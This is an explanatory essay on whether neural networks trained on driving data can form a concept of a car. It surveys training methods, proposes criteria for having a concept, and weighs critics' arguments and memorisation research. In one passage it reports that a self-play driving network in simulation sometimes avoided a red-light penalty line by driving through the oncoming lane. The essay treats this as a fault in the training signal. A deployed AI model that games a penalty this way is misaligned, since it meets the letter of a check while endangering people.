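# Can a neural network trained on driving data learn what a car is?

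## What would it mean for a driving network to know what a car is?

A driving network is a neural network trained on recorded or simulated driving to turn real or simulated sensor data into a path, a control command or a forecast of the scene. Companies now run such networks in cars on public roads. Some critics hold that the networks have only stored responses to situations and contain no abstract model of the things around the vehicle, including other cars. Others think nothing could drive well in traffic without such a model. The disagreement is hard to settle because "knowing what a car is" can mean anything from labeling a photograph correctly to understanding what cars are for.

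Suppose a tow truck is pulling a pickup backwards, with the pickup's rear wheels hanging from the hoist. Its front wheels are on the road and turned, so it trails at an angle and takes up part of the next lane. A driver coming up behind sees a grille and two headlights, which usually means a vehicle is coming the other way. Two driverless Waymo robotaxis hit a pickup in this position in Phoenix in December 2023, according to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024), a filing with NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator.

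A person who knows what a car is can quickly work out that the pickup is moving away, even though its headlights face them. Nobody is driving it, so its turned front wheels don't mean it is about to turn. It will stop when the tow truck stops, and its own brake lights may never come on, so the person watches the tow truck's lights instead. The pickup may also swing wide in a bend. Few drivers have seen enough pickups towed backwards to have learned all this case by case. They infer it from knowing that cars have fronts, drivers, wheels and weight, and from working out what follows when some of the usual facts don't hold.

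### Training and representation

A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic operations with many adjustable numbers, called weights. *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars* (Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues, 2016) gives an early and clear account of how driving data set those weights. The team mounted cameras behind a windscreen, let people drive, and logged the steering with each frame. They collected about 72 hours of driving for a network of some 250,000 weights. For each image, the network computed a steering command. The training program compared this with the desired command, normally the human driver's own, and adjusted the weights slightly to reduce the difference. Training therefore searched for weights θ that make the average of (f_θ(x) − s)² small, where x is an image, f_θ(x) the network's steering and s the desired steering. This is the simplest form of imitation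 learning, and its objective does not mention cars. Whatever the network learned about the world, it learned because doing so helped to reduce the steering error, or at least did not increase it.

After training, the weights stay fixed, but the network's activity, the numbers that each layer computes and passes on, changes from frame to frame. A representation is a pattern of this activity that carries information about the input. Bojarski and colleagues looked at the activity in the first two layers and saw the outline of an unpaved road, although nobody had labelled road outlines. A picture of a forest produced mostly noise. So a network can find something useful that its trainers never labelled. But two pictures are weak evidence, and they concern roads rather than cars. The team had kept only frames in which the driver stayed in lane, a task for which other cars matter relatively little.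 Their method of generating extra training images also warped the cars, and they reported that this did no great harm.

### Kinds of driving network, and where "car" comes from

Five broad kinds of system are in use in 2026. They overlap a good deal and differ in how much information about cars their makers supply.

The oldest kind of driving system divides the work into separate stages for perception, prediction, planning and control. Annotators draw boxes around the cars in recorded images and a detector learns to reproduce the boxes, so people supply "car" as a label. Tampuu, Matiisen and colleagues (2020) point out in *A Survey of End-to-End Driving* that the later stages commonly receive a three-dimensional box for each moving object and cannot recover anything the box leaves out. Their example is a ball that rolls into the road. In a residential street, slowing down is sensible because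 a child may be running after the ball, but on a motorway, hitting it may be less risky than braking hard. A staged system can handle both cases only if its engineers have added "ball" to the list of detectable objects and given it different penalties in different places.

End-to-end training uses the error in the final driving decision to adjust the weights all the way back to the sensor input. Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) names Tesla, Wayve and Waabi as companies taking this route. Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, found that the term now covers many systems with considerable internal structure, and that imitation of human or expert driving is still the dominant training signal. For the question of cars, a network's training labels matter more than whether it is called end-to-end. Hu, Liu and colleagues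 (2025), in *Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving*, separate networks that learn from driving actions alone from networks that also learn perception tasks such as tracking and mapping. UniAD, an influential 2023 design, belongs to the second group and also trains on object detection. Such a network learns the category "car" from labels, even if engineers remove the labelled outputs before deployment, which Guan and colleagues note is possible. An action-only network has to learn the category without labels or drive without it. It may also learn cues that bounding boxes can't represent. Tampuu and colleagues suggest that in the dark it could learn to infer a hidden car from the reflection of its headlights.

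In simulated reinforcement learning, a network learns from a score instead of human examples. It tries actions, the simulator rewards or penalizes them, and training makes the better-scoring actions more likely. Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, trained networks this way on a map of Tartu, Estonia. Instead of camera images, the network received the position, dimensions, heading and speed of up to 63 nearby objects. The team deliberately withheld each object's type because the perception system on their real vehicle does not distinguish pedestrians from vehicles. If the type matters, the network must infer it from size and speed. Any concept of a car it learns would therefore be of a moving rectangle, without doors, lights or occupants. These cars may also behave differently from human-driven ones, since in self-play the same network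 drives the other moving vehicles. Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, warn that pure self-play can produce driving conventions incompatible with people's, and they add 30 minutes of human driving data to correct this.

World models predict how a scene will develop, often as video. A model that learns from plain video is trained to predict the later frames, so nobody has to label anything, and the model is left to find cars in the pixels. Other designs predict which parts of space will be occupied, and Hu and colleagues note that these rely on expensive three-dimensional annotation. Calling a system a world model therefore doesn't tell us what information its makers supplied. Waymo (2026) presented a world model that generates camera and lidar images for simulation, including scenes with a vehicle driving the wrong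 way. Waymo's earlier *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes generating such images from a compact, structured description of the scene. A description of that sort already lists other road users as separate items.

Systems built on vision-language models start from a network that has been trained on text and pictures before any driving data. It learns the word "car" from captions and sentences, along with a great deal about doors, engines and tow trucks. Waymo gives the example of a burning vehicle beside a clear lane. There is room to drive past, but the language model can signal that the car should turn round or take another route. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes these models as too slow for real-time control and limited in spatial awareness, so the company runs one alongside a faster network that fuses the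 sensor data.

That faster network outputs both explicit objects and learned lists of numbers. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think* explains the contrast. In early systems, a programmer decided what to record about a vehicle, perhaps its type, its speed and whether a turn signal was on. A learned "object vector" is a list of numbers whose meaning depends on what helped the system drive during training. Understanding AI suspects that Waymo's present system uses such vectors, but the company gave it few details.

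How a network was trained affects what we can conclude from finding a pattern inside it that responds to cars. If annotators labelled millions of cars for the training data, the pattern mainly shows that the labelling worked. The same pattern would reveal more about what a network can learn from driving data if the network had learned from steering or raw video.

### What the sceptical claim denies

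The critics' position contains three claims, and one can accept any of them without the next.

The boldest view is that the network stores something like a very large table of situations and reactions, and responds to each new scene with the reaction for the most similar stored situation.

A more moderate critic grants that the network handles scenes unlike any in its training, but denies that what carries over is abstract. It might be a rule about red lamps at a certain height in the image, or about a dark patch under a bright shape. Sisask and colleagues found a similar case with traffic lights. Their simulator represented a red light as a line across the lane entering the junction and penalised crossing it. In about 16 per cent of the 110 red-light violations they inspected, the vehicle had gone round the line by way of the oncoming lane. The network had learned to avoid the line, but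 the penalty also applied only to the line, so the episode is as much a fault in the training signal as a limit of the network.

The remaining claim is that the network has no map linking a car to its properties and to other things. A network could learn to brake for anything large and closing fast, from any angle and in any weather. It would then have an abstract representation rather than a table of stored cases, but it would still have nothing linking the large closing thing to a driver who may have seen you, or to a tow truck pulling it. In my reading, understanding the towed pickup depends mostly on such links, since every inference in that scene goes from one property of a car to another.

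Each claim has a weaker form, that present networks trained on driving data *have not* formed the concept of a car, and a stronger form, that such networks *cannot* form it. A single network with the concept would refute the stronger form, but no number of networks without it would prove that form, since more data or a different training signal might have produced the concept.

### Two meanings of "ontology"

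Writers on both sides often frame the dispute as whether a network has an "ontology", a word with two meanings. In philosophy, and in much writing on AI, an ontology is a model of what kinds of things exist, what properties they have and how they relate. Engineers also use the word for the fixed list of categories an annotator can choose from: car, truck, cyclist, pedestrian. "Label set" is a clearer name for this list. In a label set, "car" is one entry among others, and adding "ball" adds another entry but no information about how balls relate to children.

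A detector may label many kinds of object without having any information about what they are likely to do. The Tartu networks have no labels for kinds of road user, but they could in principle treat long, fast objects and small, slow ones as different kinds of thing that behave differently.

A network can have an ontology without having one part that works out what is there and another that decides what to do about it. Bojarski and colleagues cautioned that end-to-end training allows no clean break between the layers that extract features and the layers that steer. The concept "car" might be spread over many layers, so someone looking for it in one place might find nothing.

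### Five criteria

Five criteria make the question one that observation can answer.

To meet the criterion of *sameness across appearances*, a network must treat a car as the same kind of thing whether it is seen from the front, from the side, half hidden by a hedge, or as two headlights in the rain. It must also tell a car from a photograph of a car on a billboard, because a network that responded identically to both would be tracking only appearance. A network fails the criterion if it reliably follows cars from behind but plans a path straight through one stopped sideways across the lane.

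Cars also go on existing when nobody can see them, a property called *persistence over time*. When a hatchback passes behind a parked bus, a competent driver expects it to come out at the other end at about the same speed. A network lacks a sense of persistence if its planned path moves into the hatchback's space as soon as the bus hides the car. Some designs make persistence impossible to represent. For example, one of the two networks that Sisask and colleagues trained receives input only from the current moment, so it keeps no information about an object that drops out of that input.

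*Connected properties* is the criterion closest to the ordinary idea of knowing what something is. A car has a front and normally moves that way. It has a driver, who may or may not be looking, and doors that open into traffic, and when parked it may pull out. To meet the criterion, a network must use one property as grounds for expecting another. For example, when somebody gets into the driver's seat of a parked car, the car becomes more likely to pull out and the door less likely to open again soon. A network would lack such a connection if it moved over only once a door was already in its path, and never when it saw a person inside reach for the handle. So would a network that treated the towed pickup's headlights as proof of where it was heading.

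A network may carry information that it never uses. Researchers can often read a fact from a network's internal activity with a linear probe, a simple classifier trained for that purpose, but this does not show that the fact affects the driving, so evidence of *use in decisions* is also needed. Guan and colleagues describe how a jointly trained network may rely on the vehicle's own motion or on route signals and make too little use of what the cameras show. Such a network could mark every car correctly and still plan as though the road were empty. Researchers could detect this by altering only the internal activity that represents a car ahead and finding that the planned path does not change.

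The last criterion is *application to new cases*. Drivers who come across an overturned car, a car with a wardrobe strapped to it, or a three-wheeled delivery van of an unfamiliar make apply what they already know, with adjustments. To test a network for this, researchers have to deliberately keep some kind of vehicle or situation out of the training data. If the network handles familiar vehicles but fails on the held-out ones in otherwise similar scenes, what it learned is narrower than the concept "car". Guan and colleagues make a similar distinction when they ask whether a network has learned free space and occupied space as concepts or as correlations in a dataset.

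A network can meet each of these criteria in part. It may keep track of a hidden car for half a second or half a minute. It may connect a car's front with its direction of travel but represent nothing about doors. People's knowledge of cars also varies. A small child who calls every lorry a car has part of the concept, and many good drivers could not say what a differential does. A network can therefore be strong on one criterion and weak on another, and a single verdict on whether it "knows" what a car is would hide that.

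The criteria also leave out consciousness. They concern the information in a network's activity and what the network does as a result, and one can establish both without deciding whether the network is conscious. Tampuu and colleagues observe that people often remember very little of a route they have just driven, and take this as a sign that driving demands little conscious attention. Since these drivers still know what a car is, human driving gives some reason to set consciousness aside.

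Language is also unnecessary, since a dog that waits at the kerb for a car to pass meets some of the criteria without any words. Language is not sufficient either, because a system could describe the towed pickup perfectly while planning a path into its side. Guan and colleagues list such a mismatch between explanation and action among the risks of language-based driving systems.

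## What are the arguments that it cannot?

Most arguments that a driving network cannot learn what a car is start from general claims about neural networks, computation or the brain. Few of the critics were writing about the concept of a car in particular, so readers have to work out what the arguments imply about it. An argument that would also prove that a brain cannot learn what a car is must be wrong somewhere, because people do learn this. It also matters whether an argument leads to predictions that someone could check by watching a network drive or by examining its activity.

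### Lookup

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and emeritus professor at New York University, has argued since the 1990s that neural networks generalise poorly beyond their training examples. In 2022 Marcus, in *Dear Elon Musk, here are five things you might want to consider*, wrote that Tesla's cars were, so far as he knew, mostly doing "a kind of glorified hash-table-like lookup", and he mentioned one that had driven into a parked jet. A hash table stores each answer under a key and returns it when the same key comes up again. Spelled out, the argument is:

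1. A trained network responds to a scene with whatever suited the most similar scenes in its training data.
2. Traffic keeps producing scenes that are not similar enough to any of them.
3. An abstract concept of a vehicle would cover those scenes too, because it does not depend on similarity.
4. So the network has no such concept, and more training of the same kind is a poor way to get one.

Marcus hedged his comparison of a neural network to a hash table, and his argument depends only on the weaker claim that a network's output depends on similarity to past cases. The literal comparison fails because a hash table returns nothing for a key it does not hold, and two camera frames practically never match pixel for pixel. The early steering network that Bojarski and colleagues trained also had roughly one weight per second of recorded driving, far too few to store the pictures. Today's networks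 are much larger and could store far more, so the size of that one network does not show how much they memorise.

Marcus argues in *This one important fact about current AI explains almost everything* that a self-driving car should avoid a tractor trailer even if it has never met one at that angle before. The car should follow "a general, abstract rule" against hitting big things, and he thinks networks have no good way to acquire rules that general. His model for such a rule comes from language. English speakers add *-ed* to a verb they have never heard, however odd it sounds, but they learn *sang* and *went* case by case. Marcus and the psychologist Steven Pinker concluded that the mind has a similarity-based system for irregular verbs and a symbolic rule for regular ones. A rule against hitting big things would be abstract, but it would be much less than a concept of a car, since it contains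 nothing about drivers, doors or tow trucks.

Marcus described an experiment behind this view in an interview, AI Podcast's *Gary Marcus*. In 1998 he trained small networks to copy binary numbers from input to output, using only even numbers, which end in 0. The networks never copied an odd number correctly. A person sees at once that the task is copying, but the networks' last output unit had only been trained to produce 0.

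The failure follows from how training changes weights. In simplified form, training changes a weight by Δw = −ηδx, where x is the signal coming in through that connection, δ measures the error passed back to the receiving unit and η is the step size. The last input digit was always 0, so x was 0 on its connections and training never changed them. The last output unit could remove its error by always giving 0. The network had learned to copy the other digits, but nothing carried this over to the last one. Marcus generalizes from this that networks learn correlations between particular units, not operations on variables such as "copy the input, whatever it is".

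The result holds for networks of that kind, but a different design can remove the fault. A convolutional network, the standard design for images for many years, applies the same weights across the whole picture, so what it learns about a car on the left also holds for a car on the right. Marcus acknowledges this but replies that people built that abstraction in. He adds that one can fix the copying problem without fixing the general weakness. That may be so, but the origin of an abstraction doesn't determine whether the network has it.

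The experiment also suggests where a driving network would make mistakes. Recorded traffic shows cars in every colour, at every distance and in most kinds of light, but hardly ever upside down or travelling backwards behind a tow truck. If Marcus is right, mistakes should cluster where the training data never varied, even when the scene is otherwise easy, and this can be tested. But connections in the brain also change largely in response to local signals, so local learning alone cannot rule out abstraction. Marcus avoids this objection by holding that the brain is part network and part symbolic system.

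Marcus's view on whether networks can ever form concepts is less clear than his tone suggests. He is confident that the networks he knew had not formed abstract concepts, and he doubts that networks without added symbolic machinery ever will. In the interview, given around the time he published his book with the computer scientist Ernest Davis, he said he had never seen a deep learning system "really extract an abstract concept", which he attributed to how such systems are built and trained. When the interviewer asked whether networks might form abstractions that people cannot read, Marcus saw some truth in this but thought the answer was "at least partly no". His paper *Deep Learning: A Critical Appraisal* (2018) lists ten weaknesses, including poor transfer to new tasks and a lack of hierarchical knowledge, but recommends keeping deep learning as one tool among several. The letter to Musk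 says that unusual cases are not "a literally unsolvable problem".

### Dense sampling

François Chollet, who designed the ARC-AGI reasoning puzzles, gives a more precise argument in his textbook *Deep Learning with Python*. He describes a trained network as a smooth curve fitted to examples, and reasons roughly like this:

1. Such a curve gives reliable outputs only near its examples, so the examples have to cover the possible inputs densely.
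2. Once training ends the weights stay fixed, and the network cannot build a new model of a situation when it meets one.
3. Some situations lie far from every example, and coping with them takes a new model, put together from things one already knows.
4. So a network will fail in situations that a person could work out.

François Chollet calls what networks can do local generalisation. He imagines a network that controls a human body in a city. It would have to die many thousands of times before it learned to avoid cars, whereas people learn this without dying. In another city, the network would have to relearn most of what it knew.

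The two cases are not quite comparable, because a person learning to cross a road has the help of what evolution built into the brain and of parents' warnings. Chollet himself counts innate knowledge among the things that intelligence draws on. The example shows that networks need a great deal of data, which few people dispute, but not what they learn from it.

Chollet also concedes more than Marcus does. He thinks networks acquire abstractions fairly well during training but have no way to recombine them afterwards. On this view, a driving network might well treat a car as the same kind of thing from every angle and still fail to apply what it had learned to a pickup being towed backwards.

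The argument's weak point is its inference that a network with fixed weights cannot recombine what it has learned, because the network's activity still changes with every frame. Suppose that one direction in that activity represents which way a vehicle faces and another represents which way it moves. A vehicle that faces you and moves away is then a new sum of two familiar quantities, and the later layers may handle it correctly even though no training image showed it. The scene can differ greatly from every training example in its pixels but be close to many of them in the network's representation. Chollet would reply that training must sample the combinations too. Whether he is right about a given network depends on whether training has separated the two quantities in it, which researchers can examine.

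People presumably do something similar. A driver makes sense of the towed pickup within a second or two, which leaves little time for lasting changes in the brain's connections. If recombination were impossible with fixed connections, it would probably be impossible in much of human driving too.

Part of Chollet's evidence is out of date. He reports that language models grew about 50,000-fold between 2019 and 2025 while their score on the original ARC-AGI puzzles rose only from 0 to around 10 per cent. OpenAI's o3, a model that works through a problem at length before answering, reached 76 per cent in December 2024, at about $200 per puzzle. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, reported 97.5 per cent for a newer model in *Claude Opus 5* (July 2026). Chollet regards o3's method as a departure from classic deep learning because the system adapts while solving the problem. His claim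 therefore still applies mainly to networks that answer in a single quick pass, as a network that steers a car usually has to. The slower vision-language models that Waymo runs alongside such a network have more scope for reasoning.

Researchers could test the example of the unfamiliar city fairly by training a network in one city, running it in another without further training, and sorting its mistakes. Mistakes involving tram lanes or local customs would be weak evidence about whether the network had learned what a car is. If it stopped treating cars as cars because the streets around them looked different, Chollet would have a strong case. His position on driving is milder than this might suggest, since he thinks combining deep learning with handcrafted models is already making visible progress towards a car that can deal safely with any situation.

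### Does driving need general intelligence?

Robin Karlsson, an engineer who studied autonomous driving for his doctorate at Nagoya University, starts from the demands of the task. Karlsson (2024), in *A Predictive State Representation Framework for General-Purpose Mobile Reasoning Agents*, offers his conclusion as a hypothesis and supports it by going through the existing approaches:

1. Driving anywhere, without supervision, keeps producing situations that call for common sense. A plastic bag blowing across a busy motorway is one: it is better to hit it than to brake hard and cause a pile-up.
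2. Engineers cannot write rules for all such situations.
3. Networks that learn correlations from recorded driving are fragile outside their data, and no fixed set of data can capture a changing world.
4. Vision-language models bring common sense but have no proper memory of what is where.
5. So full autonomous driving is a problem of general intelligence, and refining any of these approaches alone will not solve it.

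He describes any driving agent by three functions. With x_t for the actual state of the world at time t, they are:

- z_t = f(x_t), what the sensors and perception deliver;
- x̂_t = g(x̂_{t−1}, z_t, …, z_0), the agent's estimate of the world;
- a_t = the action a that maximises h(a | x̂_t, a_{t−1}, …, a_0), where h scores how well an action serves the agent's goal.

The previous estimate, x̂_{t−1}, in the second line matters most for the concept of a car. The new estimate builds on it, so it can still include a car that is now hidden behind a bus. A network that maps single images to steering has no such term.

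To improve this estimate, Karlsson proposes a map-like memory, which he compares to the hippocampus, a brain region involved in remembering places. Each place on the map carries a learned list of numbers that can match several descriptions at once, so that a tabletop counts as table, surface, wood and furniture. He would use a predictive world model to fill in what the sensors have not covered, and a language model to reason about what would happen after each possible action. The system would keep learning as it drives. He built parts of this system and tested them on driving data, in a flat view from above. He left three dimensions and change over time to future work, so his tests do not yet show whether such a memory would keep track of moving cars.

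Almost everything on his list is a neural network trained on data. If he is right, a driving network needs memory, prediction and common-sense knowledge from outside the driving data. That would count against training on steering alone, but it would not show that networks are incapable of holding a concept. Karlsson agrees that deep learning can acquire "useful semantic abstractions". Knowing what a car is also takes far less than general intelligence. A dog has some of that knowledge, so a network could fall well short of full autonomy and still have much of the concept.

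Karlsson's argument does not apply to brains, because they already have the parts he wants to add. His prediction is hard to test. He treats taxis confined to one region as mainly a software engineering problem, so robotaxis that work well in chosen cities do not refute it. Companies also now use vision-language models and world models, so a car that could drive anywhere might succeed because of the additions he recommends.

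He also takes the partial progress of the past decade as evidence that learning correlations is not enough. This is weak evidence about end-to-end networks because, by his own account, the basic plan of separate perception, planning and control has changed little in more than 50 years. Google's project, which Marcus was discussing when he remarked in 2016 that its cars had only just learned to recognise leaves, grew out of the desert and city races that the US defence research agency DARPA held between 2004 and 2007. In a system assembled by hand, a mistake may come from the detector, from a category that nobody put on the list, or from a rule in the planner, so the record of such systems is little guide to what a large end-to-end network could learn. For the same reason, their successes are no evidence for end-to-end networks. This reply also doesn't answer Marcus's or Chollet's arguments,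 which concern how networks are trained and would hold however engineers arranged the rest of the car.

### Computation and understanding

Some critics think that no program could understand anything, whatever its design. Bishop (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence Is Stupid and Causal Reasoning Will Not Fix It*, holds this view and relies most on the Chinese room, a thought experiment by the philosopher John Searle. Searle imagines himself locked in a room with piles of Chinese writing, which he cannot read, and an English rulebook for matching symbols by their shape. By following the rules he returns answers as good as a native speaker's, and he still understands no Chinese. The argument then runs:

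1. Programs are formal: they handle symbols by shape.
2. Minds have content: thoughts are about things.
3. Handling symbols by shape is not enough to give them content.
4. So running a program is not the same as having a mind.

The usual reply is that Searle is only one part of the system, and that the whole system, including the rulebook, understands Chinese. Bishop answers that if somebody told the room a joke in Chinese, Searle might send out a suitable response but would never find it funny.

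Who wins this exchange hardly matters for driving networks. The thought experiment assumes perfect answers, so it yields no prediction about behaviour. A network could meet all five criteria for having a concept of a car without affecting Bishop's conclusion, because the understanding he denies to machines includes an element of conscious experience, which the criteria leave out. If brains compute, the argument implies that people don't understand either, and Bishop concludes that human understanding must involve something more than computation.

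He adds two arguments that are more technical. One comes from the philosopher John Lucas and the mathematician Roger Penrose. Suppose mathematicians' methods for proving that a computation never halts amount to one sound procedure, A, which halts only when it has found such a proof. Number all computations that take a single number as input, and let A(p, n) try to prove that the pth of them, C_p, never halts when run on n. If p equals n, A(n, n) takes a single number, so it is also on the list, say as C_k. Then A(k, k) and C_k(k) are the same computation. If it halted, it would have proved that it never halts, which is a contradiction. So it never halts, and A can never prove this, although a person who follows the argument can see it. Penrose concludes that mathematical understanding is not a procedure that mathematicians could know to be sound. Logicians have attacked the argument for decades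 without agreeing on where it fails. Even if it works, it concerns a kind of mathematical reasoning that most drivers have never attempted.

The other argument, which Bishop calls "dancing with pixies", is his own. If a program's input is known in advance, its run is a fixed sequence of states, and one can map that sequence onto the states of a simple counter or even a rock. So if running the program produced experience, the rock would have experience too, which Bishop finds absurd. This argument again concerns experience, not information about cars.

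Bishop does cite one piece of evidence that bears on the question, a set of experiments in which researchers altered inputs to fool image classifiers. The classifiers identified a 3D-printed turtle with a specially computed pattern as a rifle from every viewpoint the researchers tried, and a slightly altered picture of a van as an ostrich. People are not fooled, he writes, because they understand what turtles and vans are. This is a fair objection to those classifiers, which did badly at recognizing the same thing across changes in appearance once researchers had searched for their weaknesses. But it does not follow from the Chinese room argument, because Bishop would say that any program, even one that was never fooled, understands nothing.

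Landgrebe and Smith (2022), in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, appeal to mathematics instead. They argue that:

1. A machine as intelligent as a person would have to copy the workings of the human brain and nervous system in software.
2. Copying a system in software takes a mathematical model that predicts its behaviour.
3. Nobody can build such a model of a complex system, and never will.
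4. The brain is a complex system.
5. So human-level machine intelligence is impossible.

They compare such a machine to a perpetual motion machine, and they think that general intelligence even at the level of a crow is out of reach. They also say that their book is not about narrow successes such as image recognition. The concept of a car lies somewhere between the two. To extend the argument to it, one would have to show that a machine can represent cars only by copying a brain, and it is hard to see why that would be true. A driving network does have to model traffic, including human drivers, and a defender of the argument could say that this raises the same difficulty because humans are complex systems. But people anticipate other drivers every day without a mathematical model of anyone's brain, and the five criteria require nothing more exact than that.

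The argument does not apply to brains, because a brain does not need a model of itself to work. Its main prediction is bold, since a single machine with general intelligence would refute it, but the argument implies nothing specific about driving networks.

### Can a concept come from similarity?

Marcus remarked that he had never seen a network extract an abstract concept. In 2018, the philosopher Cameron Buckner proposed an explanation of how a network could do so, which he called "transformational abstraction" (Boge, 2024, *Functional Concept Proxies and the Actually Smart Hans Problem*).

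Buckner starts from an old empiricist idea, that people form a general notion by keeping what several things have in common and leaving out the rest. The early empiricists never explained how the mind leaves out the rest. Buckner argues that pooling does this in a convolutional network. Some units detect a feature, such as the curve of a wheel arch, at every place in the image. A pooling unit then takes the responses from a group of neighbouring places and passes on only the strongest. If four neighbours give 0.1, 0.9, 0.2 and 0, the pooling unit passes on 0.9. If the car moves slightly and they give 0, 0.2, 0.9 and 0.1, it still passes on 0.9, so the exact position is lost. Later layers detect patterns among these results and pool again. After several rounds, some units may respond to a wheel or a whole car across many changes of position and pose.

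This account directly answers the claim that networks have no way to abstract, and it fits the criterion of sameness across appearances well. But it has limits as an account of driving. A network that steers must discard a car's colour and lighting but keep its position, so it depends on training to retain the right information. Many newer networks rely less on pooling, or do without it. The account also doesn't explain how a network could link a car's headlights to its direction of travel, because it covers only what the network leaves out.

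An older philosophical objection attacks the idea at its root. Edmund Husserl raised it against the empiricists more than a century ago, Jerry Fodor revived it in the 1990s, and it carries over to convolutional networks if Buckner is right about how they work:

1. Such a network forms categories by grouping things that are similar.
2. Things are similar only in some respect. A red hatchback is like a red postbox in colour and like a white lorry in having wheels.
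3. To group by one respect rather than another, the learner needs something that stays exactly the same from case to case, and this is already a concept.
4. If the respect is just another set of similarities, the same question comes up again, without end. If the learner had it from the start, the account is circular.
5. So grouping by similarity yields approximate categories and never a true concept.

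People who accept this objection usually want to add a symbolic system to the network, one that can express "the same", "not" and "all". The objection applies to any learner that relies on similarity alone. Husserl raised it against a theory of the human mind, and those who accept it conclude that people have such a symbolic system.

The regress does seem to stop, however, with what a unit in a network computes. The unit multiplies its inputs x by its weights w and adds the results, and two scenes are alike for that unit if w·x comes out about the same. After training, w is the same for every scene, so the weights fix the respect in which scenes count as similar, and no further comparison is necessary. Training set those weights by reducing steering error, which required no prior concept of a car, much as a thermostat responds to temperature without having a concept of heat. This explains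 how a network can sort scenes consistently without already having the concept, but it doesn't establish that the unit responds to cars.

The objection still has some force where identity matters. Suppose a silver hatchback goes behind a parked bus and a silver hatchback comes out. If it is the same car, the road behind the bus may be clear. If it is only a similar one, the first car is still there and may pull out next. A network that represented only "something like a silver hatchback near the bus" could not tell these cases apart. Here the philosophical argument does lead to a prediction about persistence over time, which researchers can test with two cars that look alike.

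### Concepts or stand-ins?

Boge takes a position between the critics and the enthusiasts. He thinks networks develop something that functions like a concept in many tasks but fails in others, and he calls it a functional concept proxy, or stand-in.

On Boge's modest definition, a creature needs at least a small web of representations to have a concept, but it does not need language. It must be able to identify things and their properties, recognise them again, represent them in their absence, and combine properties freely. A creature with a concept of red, for example, must also represent a contrasting colour and two contrasting shapes, so that it can combine either colour with either shape. Boge takes this from work on a parrot named Alex, who could say in what respect two objects were the same or different, even when the objects were new to him.

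Something in a network is a stand-in for a concept, relative to a set of tasks T, if it plays the same causal role as the concept in every task in T but not in some task outside T. So one can test whether a network has only a stand-in by changing the task slightly. If links to other properties are missing, or if there are links to meaningless things, the network should make mistakes on the altered task.

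The towed pickup shows how this would work for cars. A vehicle can face towards you or away from you, and it can approach or recede. In ordinary traffic, two of the four combinations are common: oncoming cars face you and approach, and cars ahead in your lane face away and, if anything, recede. A network could drive well for a long time on a stand-in that assumes vehicles move in the direction they face. That assumption fails for a car reversing towards you, which faces away but approaches, and for the towed pickup, which faces you but recedes. A network with even the small web that Boge asks for would handle all four combinations.

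Boge gives two reasons for caution about saying that networks have concepts. He suspects that conscious experience sometimes contributes to what concepts do, and he sees little evidence that present networks are conscious. He also thinks that real concepts are open-ended. A biology student's idea of epigenetics starts out almost empty and grows as it connects to other things the student learns. Training a network minimises one predefined measure of error, which Boge thinks is arguably too narrow a goal to produce this kind of growth. He admits that having a limited number of connections is not an objection by itself, because brains have a limited number too.

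Boge's best argument against a network that learns only from steering concerns its training. He says that adding several terms to one measure of error does not make it several goals, and he contrasts this with a person who practises arithmetic and then music. The argument applies less well to a vision-language model that trains first on captioned pictures and later on driving, because that model is closer to the person in his example. Boge anticipated something similar, writing that systems with several kinds of input could make talk of concepts "a lot more defensible".

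His definition also makes the disagreement partly a matter of degree. T grows each time a network succeeds at a task it used to fail. If nobody could find a task on which a person's concept of a car succeeded and the network's stand-in failed, only the point about consciousness would still separate the two. Boge's standard for having a stand-in is low. He accepts that an automatic door presumably has one for *person*, although only because its designers put it there. In his view, deep networks differ because they develop stand-ins nobody designed. Part of his evidence is work by David Bau and colleagues, who found single units in image networks that responded most strongly to mostly one labelled kind of object. So finding a unit that responds to cars would not show whether the network has a concept or a stand-in. To tell, one would have to know what else in the network the unit connects to,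 and what the network does when a car faces one way and moves the other.

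## Do large networks memorise their training data, and does that rule out abstraction?

When Marcus compares a driving network to a lookup table, he is partly making a claim about storage. Researchers can measure how much a network stores, but they have mostly done so with image classifiers and small language models, so any conclusions about driving networks are inferred from other kinds of network.

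Suppose a network brakes correctly for a parked van that appeared in its training data. It may have stored that van, or it may have learned something that works for vans in general, and its output on that one case is the same either way. The computer scientist Vitaly Feldman, in *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (2019), tells the two apart by training twice, once with the case and once without it. For a case i with input xᵢ and correct output yᵢ, one can write the degree of memorisation as

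mem(i) = P[f_S(xᵢ) = yᵢ] − P[f_S∖i(xᵢ) = yᵢ],

where S is the training data, f_S is a network trained on all of it, f_S∖i is a network trained on everything except case i, and P is the probability over the random choices made in training. If networks get the van right 95 per cent of the time with the case and 90 per cent without it, the score is 0.05 and they hardly needed to store it. If the second figure is 10 per cent, the score is 0.85, and memorisation explains most of the success.

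To apply the test to driving data, one would have to leave out the whole encounter with a van rather than a single frame, because a frame recorded a tenth of a second later shows the same van. Steering is a number rather than a category, so one would also compare the size of the errors instead of counting right answers.

### Random labels and rare cases

The best-known demonstration that networks can memorise on a large scale comes from *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016). Zhang and colleagues took CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures in ten categories, and replaced the labels with random ones, so a truck might be labelled "frog". Since no rule connected the pictures to their labels, a network could only get them right by storing them. The networks reached perfect accuracy on the training pictures, with the same training settings that worked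 for the true labels. On new pictures they were wrong 90 per cent of the time, the same rate as random guessing.

Yet networks of the same kind do well on new pictures when they train on the true labels. This puzzled theorists because, as *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) explains, classical theory gives no reason to expect good generalisation from a model flexible enough to fit noise. So we can't conclude that a driving network has memorised its training data just because it is able to. According to *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* (2020), even networks trained on random labels pick up properties of the pictures themselves, which can help or hurt when they later train on real labels.

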